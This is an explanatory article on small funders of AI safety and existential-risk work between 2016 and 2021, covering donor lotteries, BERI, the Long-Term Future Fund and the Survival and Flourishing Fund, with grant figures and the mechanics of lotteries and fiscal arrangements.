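# Small funders of existential-risk and AI safety work, 2016–2021: donor lotteries, BERI, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

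## Why small funds appeared beside one dominant funder

Between 2016 and 2021, the donor lotteries, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) paid for research and community projects meant to lower the risk of human extinction. Much of the money went to AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. These funders were all much smaller than Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, supplied most of SFF's money and had earlier funded grants that BERI made.

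Many of the donors and recipients came from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out where money or a career does the most good. They fund malaria prevention and campaigns against battery cages as well as work on more distant dangers.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Its supporters reason that if civilisation survives, future people will vastly outnumber those alive today, so even a small improvement in their prospects could outweigh a large benefit now. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a pandemic that kills everyone or a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Longtermists give these risks special weight because no later generation could repair the damage. However, a person who expects dangerous AI within a few decades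 can also care about it for the sake of people already living.

### Who paid for the work in 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy started on AI safety in 2015, when few philanthropists took any interest, as Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. Elon Musk, one of the few, gave $10 million that year to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The institute ran an open competition for research proposals, and Open Philanthropy contributed another $1,186,000, according to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued for going further, on the grounds that the field was doing much less work than it productively could and that the activities under consideration would not duplicate those of other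 funders.

The sums then rose quickly. Holden Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, reported that Open Philanthropy made about $11 million in AI grants in 2016. Half of it, $5.56 million, went to founding the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. A machine-learning institute in Montreal received $2.4 million, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford about $2 million, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley charity that does theoretical research on AI safety, $500,000. Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the whole field, including company laboratories, spent only about $6.6 million that year. Open Philanthropy's total is higher because it counts the whole of a multi-year grant in the year of the award, while Farquhar counted money when it was spent.

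The AI total for 2017 was about $40 million, and Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* shows that most of it went to a few recipients. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, received $30 million. Three grants for technical research, to MIRI and to groups at Berkeley and Stanford, totalled $6.5 million. That left about $3.5 million for everything else in the programme.

### Why a large foundation leaves gaps

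Staff time explains a good deal of this pattern. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had one person, Daniel Dewey, working full-time on AI, and a few colleagues who spent part of their time on it. Suppose an evaluator needs forty hours to investigate a grant of any size. Giving away $10 million in grants of $250,000 would then take 1,600 hours, less than one person's working year. In grants of $25,000, it would take 16,000 hours, or about eight people working for a year. The forty-hour figure is hypothetical, but the grant sizes are close to real ones. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases last updated in January 2025, puts the median AI safety grant at $257,000 for Open Philanthropy, $100,000 for SFF and $25,000 for the LTFF.

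Even if a funder scrutinises a small grant less, it still has to draw up an agreement, check the recipient and send the money. In Open Philanthropy's early years, months often passed between a recommendation and a final grant. Karnofsky reported that the grants team halved the average wait for payment during 2017, but the organisation still felt short of operations staff at the end of that year. His *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* reports that the team handled 311 grants across all causes in 2019, with a median of 13 days from recommendation to payment. Paperwork was therefore a weaker reason for the gap by 2019 than in 2017, though grants still took work to evaluate.

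EA Funds, the platform that ran the LTFF, made the case for small grants in 2026, when it announced the LTFF's successor. It argued that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that institutional funders seldom work at a scale where they can evaluate such requests or answer them within weeks. EA Funds was raising money for a fund that would make such grants, so the argument served its interests, but the difference in median grants supports it. EA Funds also said that private donors acting alone rarely hear of smaller projects and bear nearly the full overhead of each grant, whereas a fund spreads the cost of checks, payments and reporting over many grants.

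Open Philanthropy could still make a very small grant when its staff knew of a project and thought well of it. In 2016, it gave $32,000 to AI Impacts, a small research project on the future of AI, and it later renewed its support.

Applicants whom nobody on the staff knows are harder to evaluate. An established organisation can show accounts, past work and a board responsible for the money. A person who wants to leave a job and study AI safety for six months can show a plan and perhaps some essays. To judge the plan, the evaluator needs either technical knowledge of the subject or acquaintances who can vouch for the applicant. Karnofsky wrote that in 2016 Open Philanthropy concentrated on creating room for safety research in universities and on "shovel-ready" grants to existing organisations, which largely avoided the problem. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*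 (2017) that its staff had found it difficult to evaluate the technical quality of research even at MIRI, which was well known in the field, so an unknown individual stood a poor chance of getting a grant. To address this, the LTFF left decisions largely to people who worked mainly on research or on running organisations and made grants on the side.

MIRI's case also illustrates the problem of depending on one funder. Besides having difficulty with the research, the funder's staff worried in 2016 that a large grant would signal a stronger endorsement than they intended, and they settled on $500,000. In October 2017 they recommended $3.75 million over three years, seven and a half times as much. The grants database of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists a further $6,243,750 in February 2020. MIRI could cope with such changes better than most groups because it had other donors,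 including some who had grown rich on cryptocurrency in 2017. A group with no second source of income has to plan around the opinion of a few people, and if outsiders see a large grant as an endorsement, they may well take a refusal as a sign that the group's work is poor.

Berger and Oehlsen write that Open Philanthropy deliberately funded grantees who disagreed about the nature of AI risk and its remedies, and regarded the disagreement as a strength. This guarded against backing a single theory, but it did less for groups whose work the staff could not assess or did not like, because the same staff chose which dissenters to fund. A second funder helps such groups only if it has its own money and judges differently. The LTFF had only some money of its own. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that about 40 per cent of its income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. A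 large fund can reach small recipients cheaply by passing money to a small fund, but the small fund's budget then also depends on the large fund's opinion.

Some gaps arose because universities can find it hard to pay for a web developer, an event organiser or a part-time engineer, even when they have the money. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* gives this as the reason for a July 2017 grant of $403,890, which paid BERI to provide such help to CHAI. Open Philanthropy was paying a small charity to make its own earlier grant to CHAI go further.

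### The legal forms

Most of the money passed through American charities, and American tax law shaped who could receive it. Charities that qualify under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code are exempt from federal income tax, and their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. In return, a charity must serve charitable, educational or scientific purposes. It may not enrich insiders or support candidates for office, and it may lobby only within limits. The law is stricter with private foundations, usually funded by one person or family, than with public charities, which usually have many donors.

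A charity that pays another charity can rely largely on the recipient's own legal duty to use the money for charitable ends. When it pays an individual, it must be able to show that the payment serves a charitable purpose, and it has to keep records of how it chose the person and what the money was for. A private foundation that wants to support individuals' study or research generally needs the tax authority's advance approval of its selection procedure, and it risks a penalty tax without it. The recipient often owes income tax on the grant, and further rules apply to recipients abroad. Most of this work is needed whatever the size of the grant, so the burden is proportionally greatest for the smallest grants.

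The burden on the LTFF lasted until the fund closed. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), a departing fund manager writes that grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to public policy took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed the fund. Over the years, the manager began to take into account what CEA could comfortably handle when deciding which grants to consider. The manager calls CEA's caution reasonable, and most LTFF grants caused no such difficulty.

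A project without charity status can use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages money for it. The sponsor takes legal responsibility for the spending, must keep real control over it, and usually charges a percentage. Similarly, Open Philanthropy paid AI Impacts $100,000 over two years through MIRI, a larger charity, so AI Impacts did not have to set up its own.

With a donor-advised fund, a donor pays into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. The gift is irrevocable. The sponsoring charity owns the money and can refuse a recommendation, although it seldom does when the recipient is an ordinary charity. Tax law effectively forbids the sponsoring charity from paying individuals out of such an account, so a donor who wants to support an independent researcher needs another route.

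This division between advice and ownership is why funders in this field so often "recommend" grants. Karnofsky explains that at Open Philanthropy in 2016, the word meant that a grant investigator had proposed a grant and that Tuna and Karnofsky himself had approved it, generally subject to a signed agreement and final checks.

### The vehicles and their scale

*Timeline of AI safety* lists the launches of BERI, whose grants programme Tallinn funded, and the LTFF among the main changes of 2017. The LTFF totals below come from EA Funds, and the SFF totals come from the results SFF announces after each round.

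| Vehicle | Dates | What it does | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor lotteries | From 2016 | Donors pool money, and a random draw picks one of them to direct all of it | Differs with each draw |
| BERI | From 2017 | Provides services to university research groups | $403,890 from Open Philanthropy in July 2017 |
| LTFF | 2017 to August 2026 | Appointed managers grant out pooled donations | Over 820 grants, just under $35 million, or about $42,000 a grant |
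| SFF | From 2019 | Organises grant recommendations, mainly for Tallinn | $2.0 million in 2019, $5.4 million in 2020, $19.4 million in 2021 |

Karnofsky's annual reviews give Open Philanthropy's total for AI in 2016 and 2017 but not in 2018 or 2019. For the later years, *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis, offers a rough substitute. It adjusts 107 grants from Open Philanthropy's own database for inflation and fits a straight line to the yearly sums from 2015 to 2021. The line rises by about $9 million a year, and the analysis extends it to $105 million in 2025. The values marked "trend" below are calculated back from that 2025 figure and are in 2020 dollars.

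| Year | Open Philanthropy, AI risk | SFF, all causes |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About $11 million | – |
| 2017 | About $40 million | – |
| 2018 | About $31 million (trend) | – |
| 2019 | About $40 million (trend) | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | About $50 million (trend) | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | About $59 million (trend) | $19.4 million |

The line accounts for only about 42 per cent of the variation between years, and any one year can lie far from it because a single grant can be very large. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended a five-year grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Good Ventures records it as $55 million, awarded in January 2019, more than the trend value for that whole year. Karnofsky counts it under 2018 in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*.

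That one grant also exceeds everything the LTFF gave away in nine years. The February 2020 grant to MIRI was larger than all of SFF's giving that year. In 2021 SFF gave $19.4 million, about a third of the trend value for Open Philanthropy's AI grants, though SFF's figure also covers work on other subjects. Of the two funds, only the LTFF stayed small throughout. By 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* page listed more than 320 grants totaling over $450 million. The average was about $1.4 million, roughly 33 times the LTFF's. A few very large awards raise that average, and the median Open Philanthropy grant is closer to ten times the LTFF's median.

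## Donor lotteries: one donor decides for many

The work of evaluating a grant helps to explain why Open Philanthropy made few small ones, and it is an even greater obstacle for a person with a few thousand dollars to give. A week of such a donor's time, spent reading budgets and interviewing staff, could easily be worth more than the gift. The donor also has to choose among projects that already exist, because nobody founds a charity or creates a post for $1,000. In *Donor lotteries*, Carl Shulman (2016) proposed a way round both problems. Many people pool their gifts, and a random draw gives one of them the right to decide where all the money goes. The money has to go to charity, so the winner cannot keep any of it.

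### The first lottery

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed to run a trial through his donor-advised fund at Vanguard Charitable. Shulman announced these terms in December 2016:

1. Entrants pay into Christiano's fund before the draw. They take their tax deduction for that year, whether or not they go on to win.
2. Christiano gives each entrant a range of numbers in proportion to the payment. Each $1,000 buys 1 per cent of all the possible numbers.
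3. At noon in California on 15 January 2017, everyone looks up a random number that a US government agency publishes.
4. The entrant whose range contains that number chooses charities to receive $99,000, and Christiano recommends those grants to Vanguard.

The number came from the randomness beacon of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes a new string of 512 random bits every minute. The agency signs each string and attaches a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old string unnoticed. The first ten base-16 digits of a string give a whole number between 0 and 1,099,511,627,775. Christiano could not influence the result, and any entrant could check it.

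Christiano also acted as guarantor. He promised a pot of $100,000 however little the entrants paid in, and in return he held all the unsold numbers. Entrants eventually paid in $45,650. On the original terms, he would have had a 45.65 per cent chance of adding $53,350 from his own charitable money to make up the winner's $99,000, and a 54.35 per cent chance of keeping control of the entrants' $45,650. His expected gain would have been about $457, which is the 1 per cent charge. The charge was to go to a charity of his choice, as compensation for the risk that a bad draw would leave his fund short of money for projects he cared about.

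Christiano reduced the pot to the $45,650 that 18 people had contributed (*Donor lottery details*, 2017). This guaranteed that one of them would win and left him with no risk, so he dropped the charge. The winner could still take a further bet to reach $100,000. Timothy Telleen-Lawton had given $5,050, which gave him an 11 per cent chance and every number from 0 to about 121.6 billion. The beacon produced 55,689,239,567, so he won.

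The arrangement depended on trust, since no contract bound Christiano, and Vanguard could legally have refused his recommendations. Many of the entrants knew him or one another. One reader of Shulman's post thought the idea was very good but stayed out because checking strangers' reputations would have taken too long. Vanguard's minimum contribution of $5,000 was another obstacle, which Christiano got around with donation swaps. A small donor gave to a charity that Christiano already planned to support, and Christiano cut his own gift to that charity by the same amount, which left more in his fund for the winner.

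CEA, which also housed the LTFF, took over the lottery in December 2017 (Deere 2017). Donors could enter on a website, and Christiano guaranteed a pot of $100,000. Later lotteries kept this design. Giving What We Can's *Donor Lotteries In Depth* illustrates it with three people who enter a $100,000 lottery with $20,000, $10,000 and $30,000. The guarantor holds the remaining 40 per cent of the numbers. If a fourth person enters with $50,000, the organisers open a second pot and give the newcomer the last $40,000 worth of numbers in the first pot and $10,000 worth in the second, for a 50 per cent chance of directing $100,000. Late entrants therefore cannot change other entrants' odds or prize.

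### The arithmetic and its assumptions

Suppose that twenty donors each have $5,000, and that 40 hours of research would raise the value of a gift by a fifth. A researched gift of $5,000 then does as much good as an unresearched gift of $6,000. The table compares twenty donors who each do the research with twenty who enter a lottery in which only the winner does it.

| | Each donor researches alone | Lottery |
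|---|---|---|
| Total research | 800 hours | 40 hours |
| Total gain from research | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Gain per hour | $25 | $500 |
| Research per donor, on average | 40 hours | 2 hours |
| Sum each donor directs, on average | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The comparison probably overstates how much research donors would do on their own. Few people would work a full week to add $1,000 to the value of a gift, so most would do little or none. For them, the lottery saves hardly any time. Its benefit is the extra $20,000 in value, which takes one person 40 hours of research to add.

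Entering a donor lottery does not change the expected funding for an entrant's favourite charities, though people who hear of the idea often worry that someone with different priorities will win. In this example, an entrant has a 95 per cent chance of losing control of $5,000 and a 5 per cent chance of gaining control of another $95,000, so the expected loss and the expected gain are both $4,750. Shulman allowed an exception for a common pool, where entering might help other entrants do damage if they would support harmful work and could do so more effectively with a large sum. A guaranteed pot of fixed size removes this concern, because those entrants would have had the same chance of the same prize anyway.

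The example assumes that donors are risk-neutral, valuing a 5 per cent chance of giving $100,000 as highly as the certainty of giving $5,000. This is reasonable when the pot is small compared with the cause's other funding. Farquhar estimated 2016 spending on AI safety at about $6.6 million, and $100,000 is 1.5 per cent of that. Risk neutrality is much less reasonable for a single small group. Shulman pointed out that a charity with a budget of $50,000 might well prefer a certain $10,000 to a 10 per cent chance of $100,000. A discussion under Deere's announcement extended the point to small causes. If a cause's only supporters have $20,000 between them and all enter the same $100,000 lottery, the cause has an 80 per cent chance of getting nothing.

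The gain from research must also grow in proportion to the sum. It could grow faster, since $100,000 can pay for a new post or a new organisation. It could also grow more slowly if the best project the winner finds can use only $20,000. Shulman recommended that small donors aim for between $50,000 and $500,000, and thought lotteries were least suited to people with special local knowledge. Someone who personally knows a promising researcher can help them directly, but a winner whose pot is in a donor-advised fund cannot, which limits the lottery's use for independent researchers.

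Finally, the winner has to do the research and do it well, but is chosen at random, not for skill. AnonymousEAForumAccount (2025), in *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort*, considered this the main weakness and preferred managed funds such as the LTFF, which choose their evaluators for ability. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that lotteries are useful even if winners do no extra research. A donor with ten times the money could make the same gifts ten times as large, and the donors who lose don't have to choose where to give. A winner who trusts a fund's judgement can also give it the whole pot.

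The critic doubted that a randomly chosen entrant could do better than a fund manager after 40 hours of work, and thought 500 hours more plausible. At 500 hours, the $20,000 gain in the example comes to $40 an hour, not much better than the $25 an hour for a donor who works alone. The case for research by winners therefore depends heavily on how quickly an amateur can find something that professionals have missed. The first winner's experience suggests that an amateur who already knows the right people may find it very quickly.

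Donors who hand over the decision also get less practice at making it. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, put $4,000, most of his donations for that year, into the first lottery. He allocated the rest himself, partly for practice and partly to set an example.

### What the winners did with the money

Telleen-Lawton worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity in the San Francisco Bay Area that teaches reasoning skills. In October 2017 he helped teach two of its workshops near Prague, where the Czech Association for Effective Altruism handled the venue, food, transport and supplies for about 40 people at a time. The association's volunteers impressed him. They had recently lost a director who had worked nearly full-time for very little pay, and they estimated that $20,000 would fund a replacement for a year. He planned to give $21,000 to cover the cost of sending the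 money through another charity, and eventually gave $25,000.

Telleen-Lawton (2020), in *Donor Lottery Debrief*, judged that without the grant the association would have needed at least eight more months to hire anyone. He based this estimate on conversations with Jan Kulveit, one of the association's leaders, who was well informed but hardly neutral. Even so, the grant was the largest the association had yet received, about twice the size of the next largest, and it paid for a new post. With paid staff, the association won larger grants from CEA and others, and helped to organise a summer school and a research programme on AI safety.

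His second grant came in the spring of 2020. A friend told him about Epidemic Forecasting, a new project that combined models of the pandemic with human forecasts to help governments make decisions. It needed to know at once how many forecasters and engineers it could hire, and he thought larger funders might take too long. He committed the remaining $23,500 and added some money of his own. By August the project had published some research, and drug companies had shortlisted it to help design vaccine trials. He had thought the project was a good gamble but would probably achieve nothing, so these early results are weak evidence of whether he chose well.

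More than three years had passed since the draw. With $5,000, Telleen-Lawton would have spent a couple of hours choosing among organisations he already knew. With nine times as much, he was no longer content to support well-known groups that Open Philanthropy and other institutions were already funding, and he looked for projects that would do something different because of his money. He thought the delay was possibly a significant drawback. He also thought he had lost at least $5,000 in investment returns through inattention, and that his biggest mistake was probably failing to advertise that he had money to give, which neither recipient knew until he or a friend approached them.

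Adam Gleave, an AI researcher, won the next lottery and its $100,000 in January 2018. He spent about 45 hours on the decision, close to the 40 in the example above. He wrote *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018) mainly for other donors, because several of the organisations he had chosen still needed money. In it he explained his philosophical starting points, how he had searched and how he planned to judge the grants later. One recipient was the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a very young organisation that studies how to feed people if a catastrophe destroys harvests. No established evaluator had assessed it, so Gleave had to do so almost from scratch.

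The next winner, a trader in Hong Kong named Ross Rheingans-Yoo, had $500,000, five times as much money, and moved away from funding work on the long-term future. Rheingans-Yoo began by looking for gaps that Open Philanthropy had left (*2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1*, 2020). Many wealthy donors already knew the organisations working on the far future, and Rheingans-Yoo expected more donors who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency to join them. Organisations that build the effective altruism movement were hard to judge from Hong Kong, far from the social circles of the Bay Area and London. The first $165,000 went to the European and Asia-Pacific affiliates of the Good Food Institute, which promotes substitutes for meat and other animal products, and the next grants went to neglected responses to the pandemic. Nearly two years after the draw, part of the money was still unspent.

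The two men's experiences suggest that a winner's contacts matter more than the size of the pot. Telleen-Lawton found both his projects through colleagues and friends, and concluded that living in the Bay Area had made this much more likely. A commenter in Sweden objected that projects elsewhere have more trouble getting funded because funding depends on contacts. Both of Telleen-Lawton's grants went to projects with roots outside the Bay Area, but he heard about them through people he knew there or through work that began there. A lottery can therefore send money to unfamiliar places, but only if the winner happens to have a connection to them.

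Patrick Brinich-Langlois tried to make up for this by asking for opinions in public. After winning $500,000 in the 2020–21 lottery, he listed his main options for helping the long-term future in *What would you do if you had half a million dollars?* (2021) and invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, to rate them in a survey.

### Should winners write reports?

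Gleave's thorough report made some potential entrants nervous. *Should donor lottery winners write reports?* starts from the worry that donors will stay out if they expect to have to match it and defend their choices in public. If lotteries are the best option for small donors, losing entrants does real harm. But a winner who intends to publish will probably take more care, and other donors can use the research. Using a rough numerical model, the post estimates the benefits of reports at about 300 times the costs. The estimate depends heavily on a guess at how much all small donors in effective altruism give, and on the assumption that reading a report improves their choices.

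Denise Melchin questioned that assumption. People tend to trust donors who give large sums, because most have years of experience. A lottery winner gives a large sum without that experience, so readers may trust the winner's conclusions too much. Her objection left the post's author unsure whether reports did good or harm. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that winners investigate more deeply than they otherwise would, and that their mistakes are at least fairly independent of those of the major funders. That independence was an advantage in a field where one organisation's staff made most of the large decisions.

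Another commenter thought that reports like Gleave's probably did more harm than good, even though Gleave had done the work well. The commenter argued that a winner who has to justify a grant in public will avoid projects that are new, small or risky, and projects whose merits depend on private knowledge of the people involved. Institutions already avoid these projects, so a winner who copies them gives up the lottery's main strength. The commenter guessed that winners could do two to ten times as much good by funding what institutions would not.

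A critic of this view calculated how many private choices could be worthless before the average suffered. If grants based on sound private knowledge are ten times as valuable as grants that anyone can defend in public, nine out of ten private choices could be worthless without lowering the average. If they are only twice as valuable, no more than half can be. The critic suspected that the typical entrant has no useful private information, and added that a conspicuous failure could damage the whole movement's reputation. The first commenter answered that this information is mostly trust in particular people, and that nearly everyone knows one or two whom institutions have overlooked.

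Telleen-Lawton's Czech grant supports the argument about trust, since he had watched the volunteers at work. It also weakens the argument against publishing. He explained in a few paragraphs what he had seen, why he believed in the group and what the money would buy, and nothing suggests that this made him more cautious. A short statement like his takes the winner much less work than Gleave's report did, and it still lets other donors see how much the choice depends on personal trust. It works less well when the reasons are confidential or would embarrass someone.

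CEA first proposed strongly encouraging winners to write reports, without requiring them to. A prospective entrant objected that even social pressure could be a significant burden, and Deere agreed to tell winners that they had no obligation to report. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, later ran the lottery and adopted a similar rule. It published every winner's grant recommendations and invited winners to write a fuller account, which it offered to publish anonymously.

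Few winners accepted. In 2025, AnonymousEAForumAccount wrote that nobody had published a report since the one on the 2018–19 lottery. Entrants won about $4.1 million in later draws, compared with $600,000 in the draws that Gleave and Rheingans-Yoo won. One commenter replied that a winner's research improves the grants even if it stays private. That is true, but without reports other donors cannot tell whether the later winners did any research.

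### Growth and closure

The lotteries grew quickly for a few years. Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* page lists 16 draws between January 2018 and January 2025, with pots of up to $2 million in 2022 and 2023. The pots add up to $7.4 million, but Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) puts the total winnings at $4.7 million, presumably because the guarantor sometimes won. The guarantor did win the $100,000 pot of 2018–19, and EA Funds, which organised the lottery for a time, kept that money to help guarantee later pots.

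Large pots needed a rich guarantor, and for the 2019–20 lottery EA Funds relied on discretionary money that Shulman controlled at CEA. Tristan Cook, commenting under *The 2022 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (2022), suggested that this money probably came from a $5 million grant that Open Philanthropy had made in March 2018 to set up a fund for Shulman to administer. If so, money from Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder, also backed the lotteries, though it had no say in what the winners did. EA Funds warned that CEA, which made the final decision on each grant, was likely to be wary of riskier ones, and it offered winners in the United States and Britain a donor-advised fund as an alternative.

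By late 2023 the guarantor had withdrawn, for reasons Giving What We Can said were unrelated to the lottery, and the next pot was only $100,000. In the last draw, on 29 January 2025, 21 donors contributed $108,577.65 to a guaranteed pot of $200,000, and an anonymous entrant won the right to direct it. Giving What We Can announced in April 2025 that it would stop running lotteries so it could concentrate on its pledge. It had held preliminary talks with EA Funds and CEA about a transfer, but these do not seem to have produced a successor. When a reader asked in December 2025 whether there would be a lottery that year, the reply was that Giving What We Can was not running one but donors could organise their own, as they had the first time.

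## BERI: an outside charity that does what universities do slowly

The donor lotteries helped small donors decide where to give. BERI helps university research groups that have trouble spending money they already have. It does their hiring and buying, usually for free.

### One engineer, two employers

Suppose a professor wants a machine-learning engineer for six months to turn a theoretical algorithm into working code. At a large American university, the professor's group usually has to write a job description, which the personnel office matches to an existing grade and pay range. The office then advertises the post, often for a minimum period. The group interviews applicants, waits for approval and appoints someone before seeing any of that person's work. This can take months even when everyone is competent, and the terms of the grant may rule out the post. Often a doctoral student writes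 the code instead, but gains little from it because academic careers depend mainly on papers.

BERI's 2017 grant proposal describes a shorter route. The professor tells BERI what the group needs. BERI's executive director consults advisers about how much the work would help and whether someone else would do it anyway. If the task passes, BERI finds an engineer and signs a contract for a small first project, typically lasting two months. The engineer works with the professor's group, while BERI handles the pay and paperwork. If the trial goes well, BERI offers a longer engagement; otherwise, the contract ends and BERI tries someone else. The budget allowed for several trials per role.

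The proposal gives two examples from BERI's first months, both at CHAI, the AI safety centre in Berkeley. CHAI arranged its first conference at short notice and outside office hours, when university staff were unavailable, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI also lent CHAI a professional web developer to work on its website, which a student, Smitha Milli, had built and maintained. The developer usually made changes on the day they were requested, while CHAI was still trying to hire its own web contractor through the university. Milli and a Berkeley administrator praised the help, though BERI collected their statements for a funding application.

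### The founding and the first money

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded BERI in early 2017 and ran it as a volunteer. He asked the LTFF for $50,000. On 21 March the fund paid $14,838, all the money it had. The EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund supplied the rest.

The Long-Term Future Fund's manager explained the grant in the *March 2017* (2017) payout report. The manager thought the idea made sense, knew Critch and believed he could carry it out, and expected to see within a year or two how useful BERI had been. The manager did not look closely at whether another donor would have funded BERI. BERI had almost no track record, so the decision rested largely on trust in its founder, as Telleen-Lawton's Czech grant had rested on trust in the volunteers.

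By the time BERI applied to Open Philanthropy, it had a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors. Its available money came to about $50,000, including pledges and a $5,000 loan. It asked for enough to cover a year and a half, because it could not promise people a year's work without the money in hand. The budget had three parts:

| Purpose | Cost for 18 months |
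|---|---|
| BERI's own core staff | $162,490 |
| Contractors for CHAI | $241,400 |
| Extra work for CHAI and others, if money allowed | $245,810 |

Open Philanthropy's July 2017 grant covered the first two parts exactly. At that size, BERI needed to spend 67 cents on core staff for every dollar it spent on contractors. The extra work would have lowered this to 33 cents without raising the core budget, so a service charity of this kind is expensive when it has only one client.

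Critch wanted to spend at most one day a week on management, so the core budget covered a part-time deputy director who might later replace him. BERI also drew staff from the groups it hoped to serve. In late 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute announced that Kyle Scott, who had been central to its operations for several years, was leaving Oxford to join BERI.

### The work for CHAI

The 2017 plan was to hire engineers and other staff to help CHAI develop software for an AI virtual assistant. CHAI expected to learn something from the project about keeping advanced AI systems in line with human values. The first role listed was a machine-learning engineer, who would prepare CHAI's code for public release, reproduce other researchers' results, and build and compare algorithms that existed only on paper. The list also included an event coordinator, a typesetter, a Python programmer, an illustrator,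 and a generalist for odd jobs such as finding ergonomic desks.

Open Philanthropy paid for CHAI's share of BERI's work through a series of grants:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $403,890 | BERI's core staff, and contractors for CHAI |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine-learning research engineers |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | One year of machine-learning researchers employed by BERI, and two years of support for CHAI |
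| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | A computer cluster and a part-time administrator to help run it |
| After February 2022 | $500,000 | Two years of stipends, software and computing for interns |

The five grants total about $3.0 million, more than half of what Open Philanthropy had given to found CHAI. Open Philanthropy funded the engineers because, after talking to professors and students in the group, it concluded that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering help. Its grant of November 2019 also paid for researchers, so by then BERI employed people who did part of the scientific work. BERI also used Open Philanthropy's money to buy expensive equipment for the cluster and, under a later grant, to pay student interns.

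These later grants match the proposal's first priority but not its project, since none of their descriptions mentions a virtual assistant. The terms of employment also changed. The proposal described the engineer as a contractor, but BERI's tax return for 2023, reproduced on the charity-data website Siviq, lists two full-time machine-learning engineers among its six best-paid employees, paid about $171,000 and $141,000. The return does not show which groups they worked for.

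### Opening the service to other universities

The proposal named Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as the likely second client, with a few small projects already under discussion. In January 2020 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $150,000 in general support to help it find more clients. Sawyer Bernath replaced Critch as head of BERI that year, and Critch remained chair of the board.

In May 2020 Bernath invited applications from any research group or individual at a university who worked on longtermist projects. According to *BERI seeking new collaborators* (2020), BERI had by then provided more than $1 million of support to groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. It bought equipment, software and food, kept an Uber account for researchers' travel, and hired experts. Its total support passed $4 million in 2022, when its clients also included Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology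 (MIT).

BERI later split the programme in two. New groups begin with a small trial collaboration, and the larger main programme serves established partners. Open Philanthropy gave $70,000 to enlarge the 2024 intake. BERI spent $196,602 on the trials in 2024 and $3.7 million on the main programme.

BERI also gave Open Philanthropy a way to make very small grants to university groups. Open Philanthropy paid BERI $59,400 to support Anca Dragan's laboratory at Berkeley, $35,000 for an AI governance group at Oxford, and $30,000 over three years for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT. All three grants were far below Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant. A funder that already knows the intermediary probably has less checking to do, and the professor receives help that a university might take months to arrange.

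Some projects went beyond BERI's original idea of helping university groups with sporadic tasks. In June 2022 Open Philanthropy paid BERI $400,000 for summer fellowships with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. BERI also housed the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for ten weeks. MATS, which was unlike anything in the 2017 proposal, accounted for 60 per cent of BERI's programme spending in 2023, and both of its directors were on BERI's payroll. In 2024 BERI granted $1.5 million to MATS Research, a separate charity.

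### Whether it speeds up research

BERI made modest claims about results in its proposal. It expected its collaborators to feel satisfied and supported, and argued that their satisfaction was a useful sign of success if BERI had chosen them well. It planned to record requests, refusals, contractors' hours and perhaps the hours it saved researchers, but to show these records only to funders.

The best public evidence is therefore a survey of satisfaction. In January 2022 BERI wrote to 58 people across its 14 university collaborations, most of whom it had helped in 2021, and received 28 anonymous replies. On average, respondents said that:

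- 35 per cent of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it.
- 54 per cent would have happened, but more slowly or with more of their own time.
- 1 per cent became slower or more difficult because of BERI. This average comes from a single respondent, who put the share at 20 per cent.

That leaves about 11 per cent of the projects, which would have gone just as well without BERI. In their comments, respondents mostly praised BERI's quick replies and how little administration it asked of researchers. One respondent doubted that a new organisation could have started without BERI's help. Another found the advice good about nine times in ten and wished they had sometimes followed their own intuition instead.

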